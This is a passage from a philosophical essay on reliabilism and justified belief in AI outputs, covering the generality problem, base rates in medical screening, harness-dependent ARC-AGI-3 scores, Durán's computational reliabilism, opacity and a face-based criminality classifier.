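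Even when reliability is understood as a propensity, it has to be judged over a range of cases. Alston asks for enough cases, varied enough to rule out other explanations of success and drawn from the sorts of situations people typically encounter. A thermometer can therefore be reliable even though it would fail on the sun. Alston admits that "typical" is imprecise and that what counts as typical can change with technology, but he thinks this is the right amount of imprecision for the concept.

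### The generality problem

We can apply the formula only if we know which process we are talking about. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have no good way to specify this. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. A single chain of events, running from the light on the leaves to her brain, caused her belief. That chain happened only once, so only a type of process can be right most of the time.

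But the chain of events that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and, because she was looking through a window pane, identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are fairly reliable when they form beliefs by sight, but they are generally hopeless at identifying trees behind solid obstructions, because most solid obstructions are not transparent. Reliabilism has no implications about Smith's belief until someone specifies the relevant type.

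Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. There must be a general principle for choosing the type, the principle must lead to sensible verdicts, and it must not covertly bring in another theory of justification. For example, a principle that sorted all processes into "believing on adequate evidence" and "believing on inadequate evidence" would fail the third condition, because it would just restate evidentialism.

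Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad. A quick glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Categories can also be too narrow, a problem Feldman described in earlier work that Alston quotes. If a category has only one instance, the process is perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true, so every true belief counts as justified.

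Alston thinks the propensity reading solves this problem, because even a type with a single actual instance has a proportion of true beliefs that it *would* produce. This works for Smith, whose attention may wander, but less well for much software. An image classifier with no randomness always gives exactly the same picture the same label, so if the type is "labelling this very picture", its propensity to be right is either 0 or 1.

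Alston's own solution is to define the relevant type by the rule a believer's mind follows in getting from input to belief, which he calls a function. The rule takes account of some features of experience and ignores others. Someone who recognises a maple, for example, responds to certain shapes and colours, and would have formed the same belief if the bark had looked rougher. Conee and Feldman object to a simpler version of the idea, on which each process belongs to a natural kind. They argue that Smith's process belongs to several, since it is electrochemical, perceptual and visual. They acknowledge that this version was not Alston's final view.

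A learned system is a difficult case for Alston, even though a trained network computes a function that engineers can write down. The network computes the same function for every picture, so the function does not distinguish the sorts of pictures it is good at from the sorts it is not. Alston also counts only what happens in the believer's mind as part of the process. A user who trusts the system simply follows the rule of believing whatever appears on the screen, and that rule does not separate the good cases from the bad ones either.

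### Reliable on some inputs only

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) quotes the philosopher Buijsman, who holds that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a method for choosing the range of cases. Buijsman imagines a user who cannot see a picture and relies on an image classifier to tell her what it shows. The classifier labels the picture "dog", and she believes it. The classifier was right on more than 90 per cent of held-out pictures.

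An image classifier would do far worse over all possible inputs than on the ones it normally gets. Most arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, for which no label is correct. Someone can slightly alter a photograph of a yellow bus so that a classifier labels it "ostrich". Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles and found that a classifier got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong. It mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Later classifiers may do better with scooters, but the argument depends only on a system doing well on the pictures people normally give it and badly on the rest.

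Buijsman reasons that the user can have justified beliefs about ordinary pictures. If justification requires reliability, and the process is unreliable over all possible inputs, then it must only need to be reliable over some smaller range of them.

BonJour would presumably question the first step, since the user knows hardly more about the classifier than Norman knows about his clairvoyance, though Buijsman supposes that someone has probably told her it tested well, and nobody told Norman anything similar. A reliabilist would find it harder to object, because denying the first step would mean giving up nearly all beliefs based on learned systems, including the many formed where such systems do better than people.

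Alston's restriction to typical situations already excludes static and doctored buses. Buijsman argues that this is not enough, and cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of programs that judge a person's gender from a photograph. Accuracy was around 99 per cent for white men, but 65.3 per cent in the worst case among the other groups. All of these faces are typical. If a program meets equal numbers from the best and worst groups, its reliability over typical cases is about 82 per cent, which is too low for the best group and too high for the worst.

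Buijsman therefore restricts the range in two ways. The first restriction concerns what the belief is about. If the classifier's label is "hammer", the only cases that count are those in which it gives that label or the picture contains a hammer, so missed hammers count against it. The second restriction concerns the input. Pictures count only if they are sufficiently similar to the actual one, by some measure of distance between inputs, and differ from it in plausible ways, so a face could have a slightly different nose but not a third eye.

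Buijsman also requires that the success not be accidental. In a story by Henderson and Horgan, Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. She now assumes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in a region full of fake barns where all the yellow buildings, and no others, are real barns, so her method works perfectly there by luck. A classifier that recognises the kinds of faces its developers trained it on is not lucky in this way. Buijsman leaves a full account of what makes success non-accidental for later work.

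### Describing the process more narrowly

A critic could keep the same range but describe the user's process more narrowly, as "believing the classifier's labels for upright vehicles in good light". That process would be reliable over all its instances. Buijsman replies that the main accounts of how to choose a process type do not allow this narrower description.

Three accounts of how to classify belief-forming processes put the good and bad cases in the same type. Comesaña classifies processes by the believer's evidence. The user's evidence is that the computer gave a certain label, whether or not the scooter was upright. Olsson and Jönsson rely on how people ordinarily describe a belief's origin, and people would say that the user believes the label because the AI said so. Lyons looks at the believer's mental steps and whatever makes a systematic difference to them. The angle of an unseen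 scooter makes no difference to the mental steps of someone reading a label.

James Beebe's account does produce narrower types, because it divides a process by any factor that makes a statistical difference to its success. But it keeps dividing until it has separated the successes from the failures. Lyons gives the example of a person who multiplies whole numbers by adding them. This method gives the right answer for one in 100 pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, one in nine pairs from 1 to 3, and one in four pairs using only 1 and 2. For 2 × 2 alone, it is always right. Beebe's account therefore absurdly implies that the person's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 comes from a perfectly reliable process.

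This is a good reply to the accounts it covers, but it works only if the user knows almost nothing. Suppose she can see the pictures and has learned that the classifier is bad at odd angles, so she believes its labels only for upright vehicles. Her evidence and what goes on in her mind now differ between upright vehicles and those at odd angles, so Comesaña and Lyons would give her the narrow type after all.

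The two approaches also differ less than Buijsman's argument suggests. Anyone who can specify "pictures within a certain distance of this one" as a range can also specify "believing the label for a picture within that distance" as a type, and the reliability will be the same number. The hard part in both cases is choosing the distance. A very small distance shrinks the range towards the single case, while a very large one includes the scooters and the static again. Buijsman says the range should be reasonably large but not too large, and he forbids choosing it by looking at where the system succeeds. These conditions deal with 2 × 2, but they are not yet the general principle Conee and Feldman asked for.

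In practice, people who test and use a system can choose a range of cases to suit their question, provided they state the range. A hospital that wants to know how reliable a system is for its own patients has a reason to count those patients, whatever a theory of justification would require.

### The same test in two clinics

The choice can matter a great deal even when a system performs exactly as well as before on each kind of case. Suppose a learned system examines scans for a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 90 per cent. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 95 per cent. A specialist clinic where 30 per cent of patients have the disease uses it first, and then a general screening programme where only 2 per cent do. For every 1,000 people, the expected results are:

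| | **Specialist clinic (30% ill)** | **General screening (2% ill)** |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 270 | 18 |
| Ill but missed | 30 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Healthy and cleared | 665 | 931 |
| Share of all results that are right | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of positive results that are right | about 89% (270 of 305) | about 27% (18 of 67) |

Overall accuracy is given by the formula from the start of this section, with ill and healthy people as the two kinds of case. In the clinic it is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.935. In the screening programme it is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.949. It is slightly higher in the screening programme because the system is more accurate for healthy people, and nearly everyone screened is healthy.

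Meanwhile, a positive result goes from being right about nine times in ten to being right about one time in four, because there are now so many healthy people that the 5 per cent the system wrongly flags outnumber the ill people it finds. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they might not if people at the screening programme have milder forms of the disease.

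High overall accuracy can also be easy to achieve. A program that called everyone healthy without looking at a scan would be right 98 per cent of the time in the screening programme, three percentage points more than the real system, but it would miss everyone who was ill.

"Believing the system's results" is therefore a reliable process both at the clinic and in the screening programme, while "believing that someone is ill because the system flagged her" is reliable only at the clinic. A woman who has just received a positive result will care about the second description. Buijsman's restriction to what the belief is about also favours that description. Among the flagged people and the missed patients together, the system is right in 270 of 335 cases (about 81 per cent) at the clinic and 18 of 69 (about 26 per cent) in the screening programme.

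His restriction to similar inputs does not explain the drop, however. Ill people's scans might look the same in both places, and so might healthy people's. The same possible scans would then count as similar, but how often each comes up has changed. A distance measure determines which cases are in the range, but calculating a number also requires the weights w₁ and w₂.

### Two scores on one day

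How we describe a process can make a similar difference for the most advanced systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra and published two scores on the same day. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in the other.

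The setups differed in their harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter setup also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

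The amount of reasoning did not explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that it repeated a comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

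OpenAI had complained about Sol's low score in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3 per cent, against 7.8 per cent in the official harness. That is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

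These percentages reflect how many actions the AI took as well as which levels it completed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 1. An AI that completed every level but always took a quarter more actions than the human would score 64 per cent, so Astra's 62.7 does not mean that it failed at more than a third of the games. Still, the two scores are a practical example of the generality problem, because "GPT-6 Astra playing ARC-AGI-3" describes two processes that perform very differently.

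The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has suggested a principle for choosing between them. A harness is not allowed if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. General settings that every customer can use are fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Another result The Decoder describes illustrates the reason for excluding such harnesses. With a harness hand-made for one game environment, the model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in that environment and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one.

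Chollet's principle is better than picking whichever score one prefers, but it still permits both of Astra's scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapter score is better for a customer who will use the model with those settings switched on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9 per cent as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both results.

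### Rare but gross errors

Measuring reliability by the proportion of correct results gives a trivial error the same weight as a disastrous one. In a 2020 talk that Durán quotes and tries to answer, the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a single error can be so bad that we should stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes that proportion. Durán illustrates this with a face recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then picks out an innocent person.

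His real example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed because a number for horizontal velocity was too large for the space meant to store it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. One failure after so many successes is statistically negligible, but nobody would have called the software reliable for Ariane 5 afterwards.

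Durán thinks the challenge is serious and replies with conditions for keeping, suspending or withdrawing trust. If an error might be random, he thinks users should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may be what he calls epistemic bad luck, and people can still regard the system as reliable. If circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face recognition cameras, users should suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.

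Other errors show that people trusted the system for the wrong reason. Durán discusses a network that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. The figure came almost entirely from matching facial features between training and test photographs, and no theory of crime supported it. He thinks users should give up such a basis for trust when a better one becomes available.

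Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán relies on doctors and scientists to question the output in such cases and, if necessary, overrule earlier judgements about the system.

The test for random errors has an odd consequence for learned systems. A classifier without randomness will repeat every mistake on the same picture, however isolated the mistake is. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 50 will probably not give it again on the second try, but even if we call the answer bad luck, the 2 per cent chance is part of the chatbot's propensity and counts against its reliability.

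As Durán says, his other conditions mostly concern when people should regard a system as reliable, which is a matter of subjective reliability. Much of what is right in Humphreys's objection also concerns subjective reliability, because a gross error can be strong evidence of a hidden defect. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 99 per cent probable that a system is sound, and that otherwise it has a defect. If it is sound, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time and makes a gross error once in a million cases. If it has the defect, it is right only 90 per cent of the time and makes a gross error once in a thousand cases. Its expected reliability is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 0.998.

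Then the system makes one gross error. Such an error is a thousand times more likely if the system is defective, so by Bayes's theorem the probability of a defect rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Expected reliability falls to about 0.91. The objective reliability hasn't changed, since the system was either sound or defective all along, but people were right to react strongly to a single case.

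The objection is still right that some errors do more harm than others. That is a good reason to record how severe a system's errors are as well as how frequent, and how severe they may be affects whether to use the system. But it doesn't mean severity should be part of reliability. If one number covers both, a system with many harmless errors can get the same score as one with a few fatal errors, and the user can't tell from the score which one she has.

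Durán also doubts that one gross error always makes a system unreliable. BenevolentAI's software identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug proved effective, but it can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán still considers the software reliable for the other patients. In effect, he makes its reliability depend on the range of cases, which is close to Buijsman's view.

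### Whether the user is part of the process

Alston and Goldman place the process inside the believer's mind. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek place it inside the computer. In their view, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Schmidt and Blatt, who use the example of the label "door, 100%", include both the software and the operator's judgement. They call the reliability of this combined process human-computer reliability.

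The screening programme shows how far this can differ from computer reliability. Suppose one doctor believes every result. Then 94.9 per cent of her beliefs about 1,000 people are true, which matches the system's accuracy. A second doctor, who knows how rare the disease is, believes the negative results but forms no opinion about the 67 people with positive ones until they have had another test. At this stage he has 933 beliefs, of which 931, or about 99.8 per cent, are true. Both doctors used the same system on the same scans, and the second doctor's only disadvantage is that he has to wait to form beliefs about 67 people.

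Durán now accepts that the process is broader than the program and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt note that he does not pursue the consequences, one of which is that no single figure describes a product's reliability for everyone who uses it. They propose assessing reliability separately for groups such as developers, trained operators and ordinary users. They accept that it can make sense to assess a machine by itself when it acts without any human involvement, since no person has to form a belief.

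The rescue robot's radiation map has trouble with sources that are not solid objects, and it currently does not show when alpha or beta radiation occurs together with gamma radiation. An officer who does not know this may take the map for a complete picture of the danger. His commander cannot learn how often he will be wrong from tests of the map alone. She would need to see how officers with his training read it in buildings like those they will enter.

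## What gives someone good grounds to regard a system as reliable

The commander could begin with a trial. Suppose she hides a radioactive source in each of 200 buildings, sends in a trained officer with the robot, and asks him to work out from the map which room holds the source. He is right all 200 times. This is strong evidence, but it does not show that he will never be wrong, because a process that occasionally fails can easily succeed 200 times in a row.

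### What 200 correct answers show

Call the error rate e, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that each one is a fresh test. The chance of 200 correct answers in a row is then (1 − e)²⁰⁰. If e is 0.1 per cent, this chance is about 82 per cent, so a perfect score is what one would expect. If e is 5 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. Statisticians often draw the line where the chance falls to 5 per cent:

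(1 − e)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5 per cent. A system with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20.

Expected reliability is an average, so it also depends on how probable each value seemed before the trial. Suppose the commander had no idea and treated every reliability r between 0 and 1 as equally probable, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A process with reliability r gets 200 out of 200 with probability r²⁰⁰, so after the trial she should weight each value in proportion to r²⁰⁰. With the integrals running from 0 to 1, the average is:

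expected reliability = ∫ r · r²⁰⁰ dr / ∫ r²⁰⁰ dr = (1/202) / (1/201) = 201/202 ≈ 0.995

Both results assume that the commander's test cases are representative of real incidents. But she may have hidden only solid sources, because they are easier to handle, while some real incidents will involve spilled liquids. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that real incidents differ so much from the trial that the officer will be right only 60 per cent of the time. The reliability she expects of the officer is then 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.916.

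A longer trial of the same kind would hardly help:

| **Chance of a serious mismatch** | **After 200 correct out of 200** | **After 2,000 correct out of 2,000** |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Halving the chance of a mismatch does far more good than running ten times as many trials.

It also matters whether the trials are independent. If the commander used only ten buildings, 20 times each, and the officer always gets the same result in the same building, the commander has in effect run only ten trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then 26 per cent and the expected reliability about 92 per cent, even before she allows for a mismatch. A system can also pass a test by using a shortcut, or because the test is flawed.

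The commander cannot judge from the 200 results alone whether 20 per cent is the right figure. She also needs to know something about the map, the officers and the incidents they will face.

### Opacity

One way to learn about the map would be to follow how the software produces it, but most modern systems are too opaque for anyone to do this completely. Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all.

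Opacity is relative to a person. In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán quotes a comparison with mathematical proofs, in which one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek interpret the relevant elements as the steps of a justification. A person may lack access to the steps, for example because the machine discards them too quickly. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a computer's circuits and writes a tiny program in machine code to display "hello world" can justify every step, so the program is not opaque to her. Lucie's bank has access to the steps behind her score but cannot survey them.

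The rescue robot is opaque partly because many people built it. According to Schmidt and Blatt, its AI functions include components from perhaps hundreds of developers, and outsiders know little about how well those developers worked or what they checked.

Durán and Formanek discuss an objection from Julian Newman, who blames opacity on poor engineering. He argues that well-designed software is modular, so people can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides information on purpose, so that a programmer can use a module without knowing how it works inside. Newman's remedy seems even less promising for learned systems, because training does not sort a network's weights into parts that an engineer designed for separate jobs.

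If people had to survey every step of a computation to be justified in believing its result, they could not justifiably believe the results of most scientific computing. In a 2004 passage included in the slides of *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys traces the problem to the need for computational speed and concludes that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. Durán and Formanek compare the situation to mathematics, where no one can check every whole number but methods such as induction justify claims about all of them. People can check some computer outputs, such as mathematical proofs, one by one, but they use a radiation map because they do not want to enter the area and check the radiation themselves.

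### Computational reliabilism and its four sources

Durán and Formanek call their adaptation of Goldman's theory computational reliabilism and offer it as an alternative to surveying the steps. In their 2018 formulation, if a person S believes a proposition p at time t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p at t is justified. The proposition may be about the world, such as a rise in Arctic temperatures, or about the results themselves, such as their being accurate enough for their intended use.

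An example from Goldman illustrates why reliability is worth having. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, so it gives no such assurance about the next one.

This principle does not tell a researcher which simulations are reliable, so Durán and Formanek add four sources from which she can find out.

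The first is verification and validation. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves its intended mathematical model, and validation compares the results with the world. A program that solves the wrong equations correctly can pass verification and still fail validation. The commander's trial is an example of validation. Learned systems usually depend more on validation because engineers can verify the code that runs a network but have no equations for recognising a door to check its weights against.

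Robustness analysis compares models that make different assumptions. If they all give the same result, that result probably does not come from a quirk of one model. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the territory into cells and tracked movement between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was affected because the model left out the detailed structure of contacts. That agreement is some reason to trust the timing, but Ajelli and colleagues gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so it could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

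Developers can also rely on a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Techniques that work tend to survive, and programmers learn from failures what to avoid. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop the beam when the software failed.

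Expert knowledge is the last source. Experts choose the assumptions behind a simulation and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Because experts can be idiosyncratic, Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself and usually give more weight to verification and validation. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They do not offer a way to measure how much each source contributes.

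### Three types of indicator

Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and replaced the four sources with a longer list of three types of "reliability indicators". In his example, people regard a microscope as reliable because its makers applied the laws of optics, because the observer knows what she is looking at, and because a scientific community can assess what she reports.

The first type of indicator concerns technical performance. It includes the system's accuracy on test cases, how developers collected and prepared the data, and how well the system performs when the domain changes.

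The second type concerns how well a system incorporates scientific knowledge. BenevolentAI's software, which suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, contains a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a twin system that makes a similar suggestion from data analysis alone. He thinks researchers would not be justified in accepting the twin's suggestion at face value, though they could accept it once clinical trials and existing knowledge of the disease supported it.

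Expert judgement also belongs to the second type, and it may be sound only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Durán's *Beyond transparency* contrasts its success in the United States with its use in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. The paper also cites reports that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities. A mismatch with local doctors is a good reason not to assume that a success rate from one country will hold in another, though it does not by itself show who was right.

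Indicators of the third type are social, such as attempts to replicate a result and debate about whether it fits what scientists already know. To show why they are needed, Durán cites a study by Caruana and colleagues, which examined software that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. The software rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. But doctors tend to assume that such predictions compare patients who receive the same care, when care varies with a patient's background.

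If asthmatics did well because hospitals treated them more intensively, someone who concluded from the output that an asthmatic patient would probably recover under her usual treatment would have been right, but concluding that she needed less treatment would have been dangerous. A test that only compared predictions with outcomes would not have revealed this difference, but someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could have noticed it.

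Durán accepts that indicators can conflict and lose their force over time, and he gives no general rule for weighing them. They can still help the commander revise her estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a serious mismatch. Suppose she learns that the developers designed the map for solid sources, and police records show that nearly all the incidents her officers attend involve such sources. She might then halve her estimate to 10 per cent, which would raise her expected reliability from 91.6 to 95.6 per cent.

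### Looking inside instead

Durán contrasts his theory with justification by transparency, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this account is correct. In the BenevolentAI case, a defender of transparency would point to the graph, which shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

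Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, report Kathleen Creel's distinction between three forms of transparency: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how its code implements it, and what happened on a particular run. The bank's list of multiplications for Lucie contains plenty of information about one run but almost none about how the network works as a whole.

Durán and Pozzi describe Quantitative Input Influence, a method that measures how much each input contributed to an output. In one example, a program classified Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam, as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. According to the analysis, the main influences were his marital status, relationship and education, though one might have suspected his country of origin.

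This is useful to know, particularly for someone worried about discrimination. But it does not show that Mr X has a low income, because an explanation can accurately describe how a program reached a false result.

Durán and Pozzi's main objection is a regress. People usually explain an opaque system with another program, which may also be biased or overlook something important. To check that program they need a third, and so on, unless they reach one they can inspect for themselves or accept one on faith.

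Computational reliabilism faces a similar regress, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Durán and Formanek require the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable to be reliable themselves, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, both sides can end the regress at something people can test. For example, researchers can try an explanation program on simple models whose workings they already know, much as one tests a thermometer in melting ice.

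Looking inside a system can also help show whether it will be reliable in conditions its tests did not cover. If doctors learn that a skin cancer program responds to the ruler lying next to a mole, they have good reason to expect trouble in a clinic that does not use rulers, whatever the program's test score. They can learn this without tracing every step the program takes, so even partial transparency can supply good grounds for judging reliability, and it can be used together with the indicators.

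### A classifier for criminal faces

Durán's main example against relying on accuracy alone is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using facial features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes.

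Wu and Zhang reported a score of 0.954, which is the area under a curve that shows how the rate of hits rises as one accepts more false alarms. If one picks a photograph at random from the criminal group and another from the non-criminal group, the network will give the first a higher "criminal" score 95.4 per cent of the time. Durán interprets the score as being right about 95 per cent of the time, but the proportion of photographs the network labels correctly is a different number, which depends on where one sets the cut-off.

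To check that the network was not just memorising photographs, Wu and Zhang assigned the two labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This suggests that the original groups of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but the difference may have had nothing to do with crime. People might, for instance, hold their mouths differently in the two kinds of photograph.

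Durán has two main reasons for rejecting the classifier. One is that developers can artificially produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, although he has no evidence that Wu and Zhang did so. The other is that the classifier is not based on a theory of crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network does not take into account. He argues that inspecting the network's inner workings would not make up for the lack of a theory, because the features that produced a label cannot also show that the label is right.

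The second reason is better, as the commander's calculation shows. Someone who knows of no reason why faces should reveal criminality ought to doubt that the result will hold for other photographs. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the classifier does no better than a coin toss on new people, and generously assumes that otherwise it is right 95 per cent of the time. Its expected reliability is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.59. She can accept the published score and still conclude that nobody should rely on the classifier.

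### Reliability or reasons to believe in it

Durán's own definition of justified belief does not support his conclusion that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the classifier is. In *Beyond transparency*, he says that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and that a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the classifier really were right about 95 per cent of people, belief in its labels would be justified, even without a theory of crime.

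Durán says that "true" can also mean scientifically valid, so he could reply that the labels lack scientific validity even when they happen to match the facts. But then reliability would depend on more than how often a system is right. Elsewhere he takes a different view of the same classifier. He and Pozzi write that it can count as reliable because of its accuracy, but that nobody can trust its outputs. They give moral and legal reasons, such as the injustice of sending someone to prison for the shape of his nose.

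The difficulty is that Durán uses the indicators in more than one way. Sometimes they are causes of reliability, since careful developers tend to produce better systems. They are also evidence, since someone who learns that the developers were careful has a reason to expect good results. At times they seem to be part of what reliability means. Careful testing can be both a cause and evidence, but if it were part of the meaning, an untested system could not be reliable even if it were always right.

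*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a more recent paper that Durán wrote with Andrea Ferrario and Alessandro Facchini, is clearer because it treats the indicators as evidence. One indicator is complementarity, which occurs when a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. If the person alone is right 55 per cent of the time, the system 60 per cent and the team 65 per cent, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong 35 per cent of the time, so complementarity does not guarantee reliability. It is not necessary for reliability either, because no team can do better than a system that is always right.

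If the indicators are evidence, computational reliabilism includes both conditions, because its definition requires objective reliability and its indicators supply subjective reliability. The walker with the untested app satisfies the definition, because the app nearly always identifies birds correctly, but has no indicators. The loan officer has an indicator, because the scoring system did well on old applicants, but no longer satisfies the definition.

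Durán and Formanek's 2018 paper already combined the two. They discuss the JJ-principle, the principle that a method can justify a belief only if the method itself is justified. They avoid scepticism by dropping this principle when a researcher forms a belief from a simulation's result. But they apply it when she claims that her way of checking the simulation is reliable, so she must give reasons for that claim. Otherwise, they argue, reliabilism could not explain why scientists verify and validate their simulations. Goldman could answer that scientists want to find out which methods are reliable whether or not the justification of their beliefs depends on it.

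Schmidt and Blatt call the result a hybrid because it requires both external justification (the process is actually reliable) and internal justification (the person has reasons to think it is reliable). They argue that the second requirement makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide people's actions, since someone making a decision has only her own evidence about which systems are reliable. This is the most sensible reading of Durán and Formanek, although it means that their formal principle states only half of their theory.

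Schmidt and Blatt also discuss a criticism that Ramón Alvarado made in 2024. The theory is supposed to let people rely on opaque systems by looking at evidence from outside the algorithm, such as track records and the standing of its developers. Alvarado holds that people still need some knowledge of how a system works to understand where its errors might come from and what they might be like. The radiation map supports his view, because the commander could have learned that liquids are a problem from a short description of the design, but not from any number of successes with solid sources.

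### Confidence in a system's trustworthiness

In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario argues that computational reliabilism is circular. On this view, we are justified in believing that a system's predictions are trustworthy because the system is reliable, and a reliable system is one that tends to make trustworthy predictions. Durán can avoid this circle by defining reliability in terms of true outputs, but Ferrario is right that the earlier versions leave it unclear what someone believes when she believes that a system is trustworthy.

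Ferrario separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. Developers measure actual trustworthiness during design, but it is generally unknown once the system is in use. Perceived trustworthiness is the impression users form as they work with the system, and both can change over time. Since trustworthiness comes in degrees, Ferrario thinks a user's attitude should too, so he replaces belief with credence, a belief held with a certain degree of confidence.

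His account, adapted from a theory by Weng Hong Tang, holds that a credence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable way of assessing systems. A way of assessing systems is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences that match the systems' actual trustworthiness.

Suppose two hospital engineers each rate a new program as 90 per cent reliable, and both happen to be right. Only the first is justified in her rating, because she ran the program on a sample of the hospital's own scans and her past ratings have nearly always been close to how reliable the programs turned out to be. The second went by how professional the program looks, and his past ratings have often been far off.

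Ferrario's proposal correctly focuses on the person doing the assessing, but it still makes justification depend on objective reliability, now that of the assessment. On his account, an engineer with an accurate instinct for good software would have justified credences even if she had no record of past ratings and no idea that her instinct worked. She would be much like Norman, except that her hunches are about software instead of the president. Subjective reliability would require her to have grounds for the figure she arrives at, such as knowledge of her own record.

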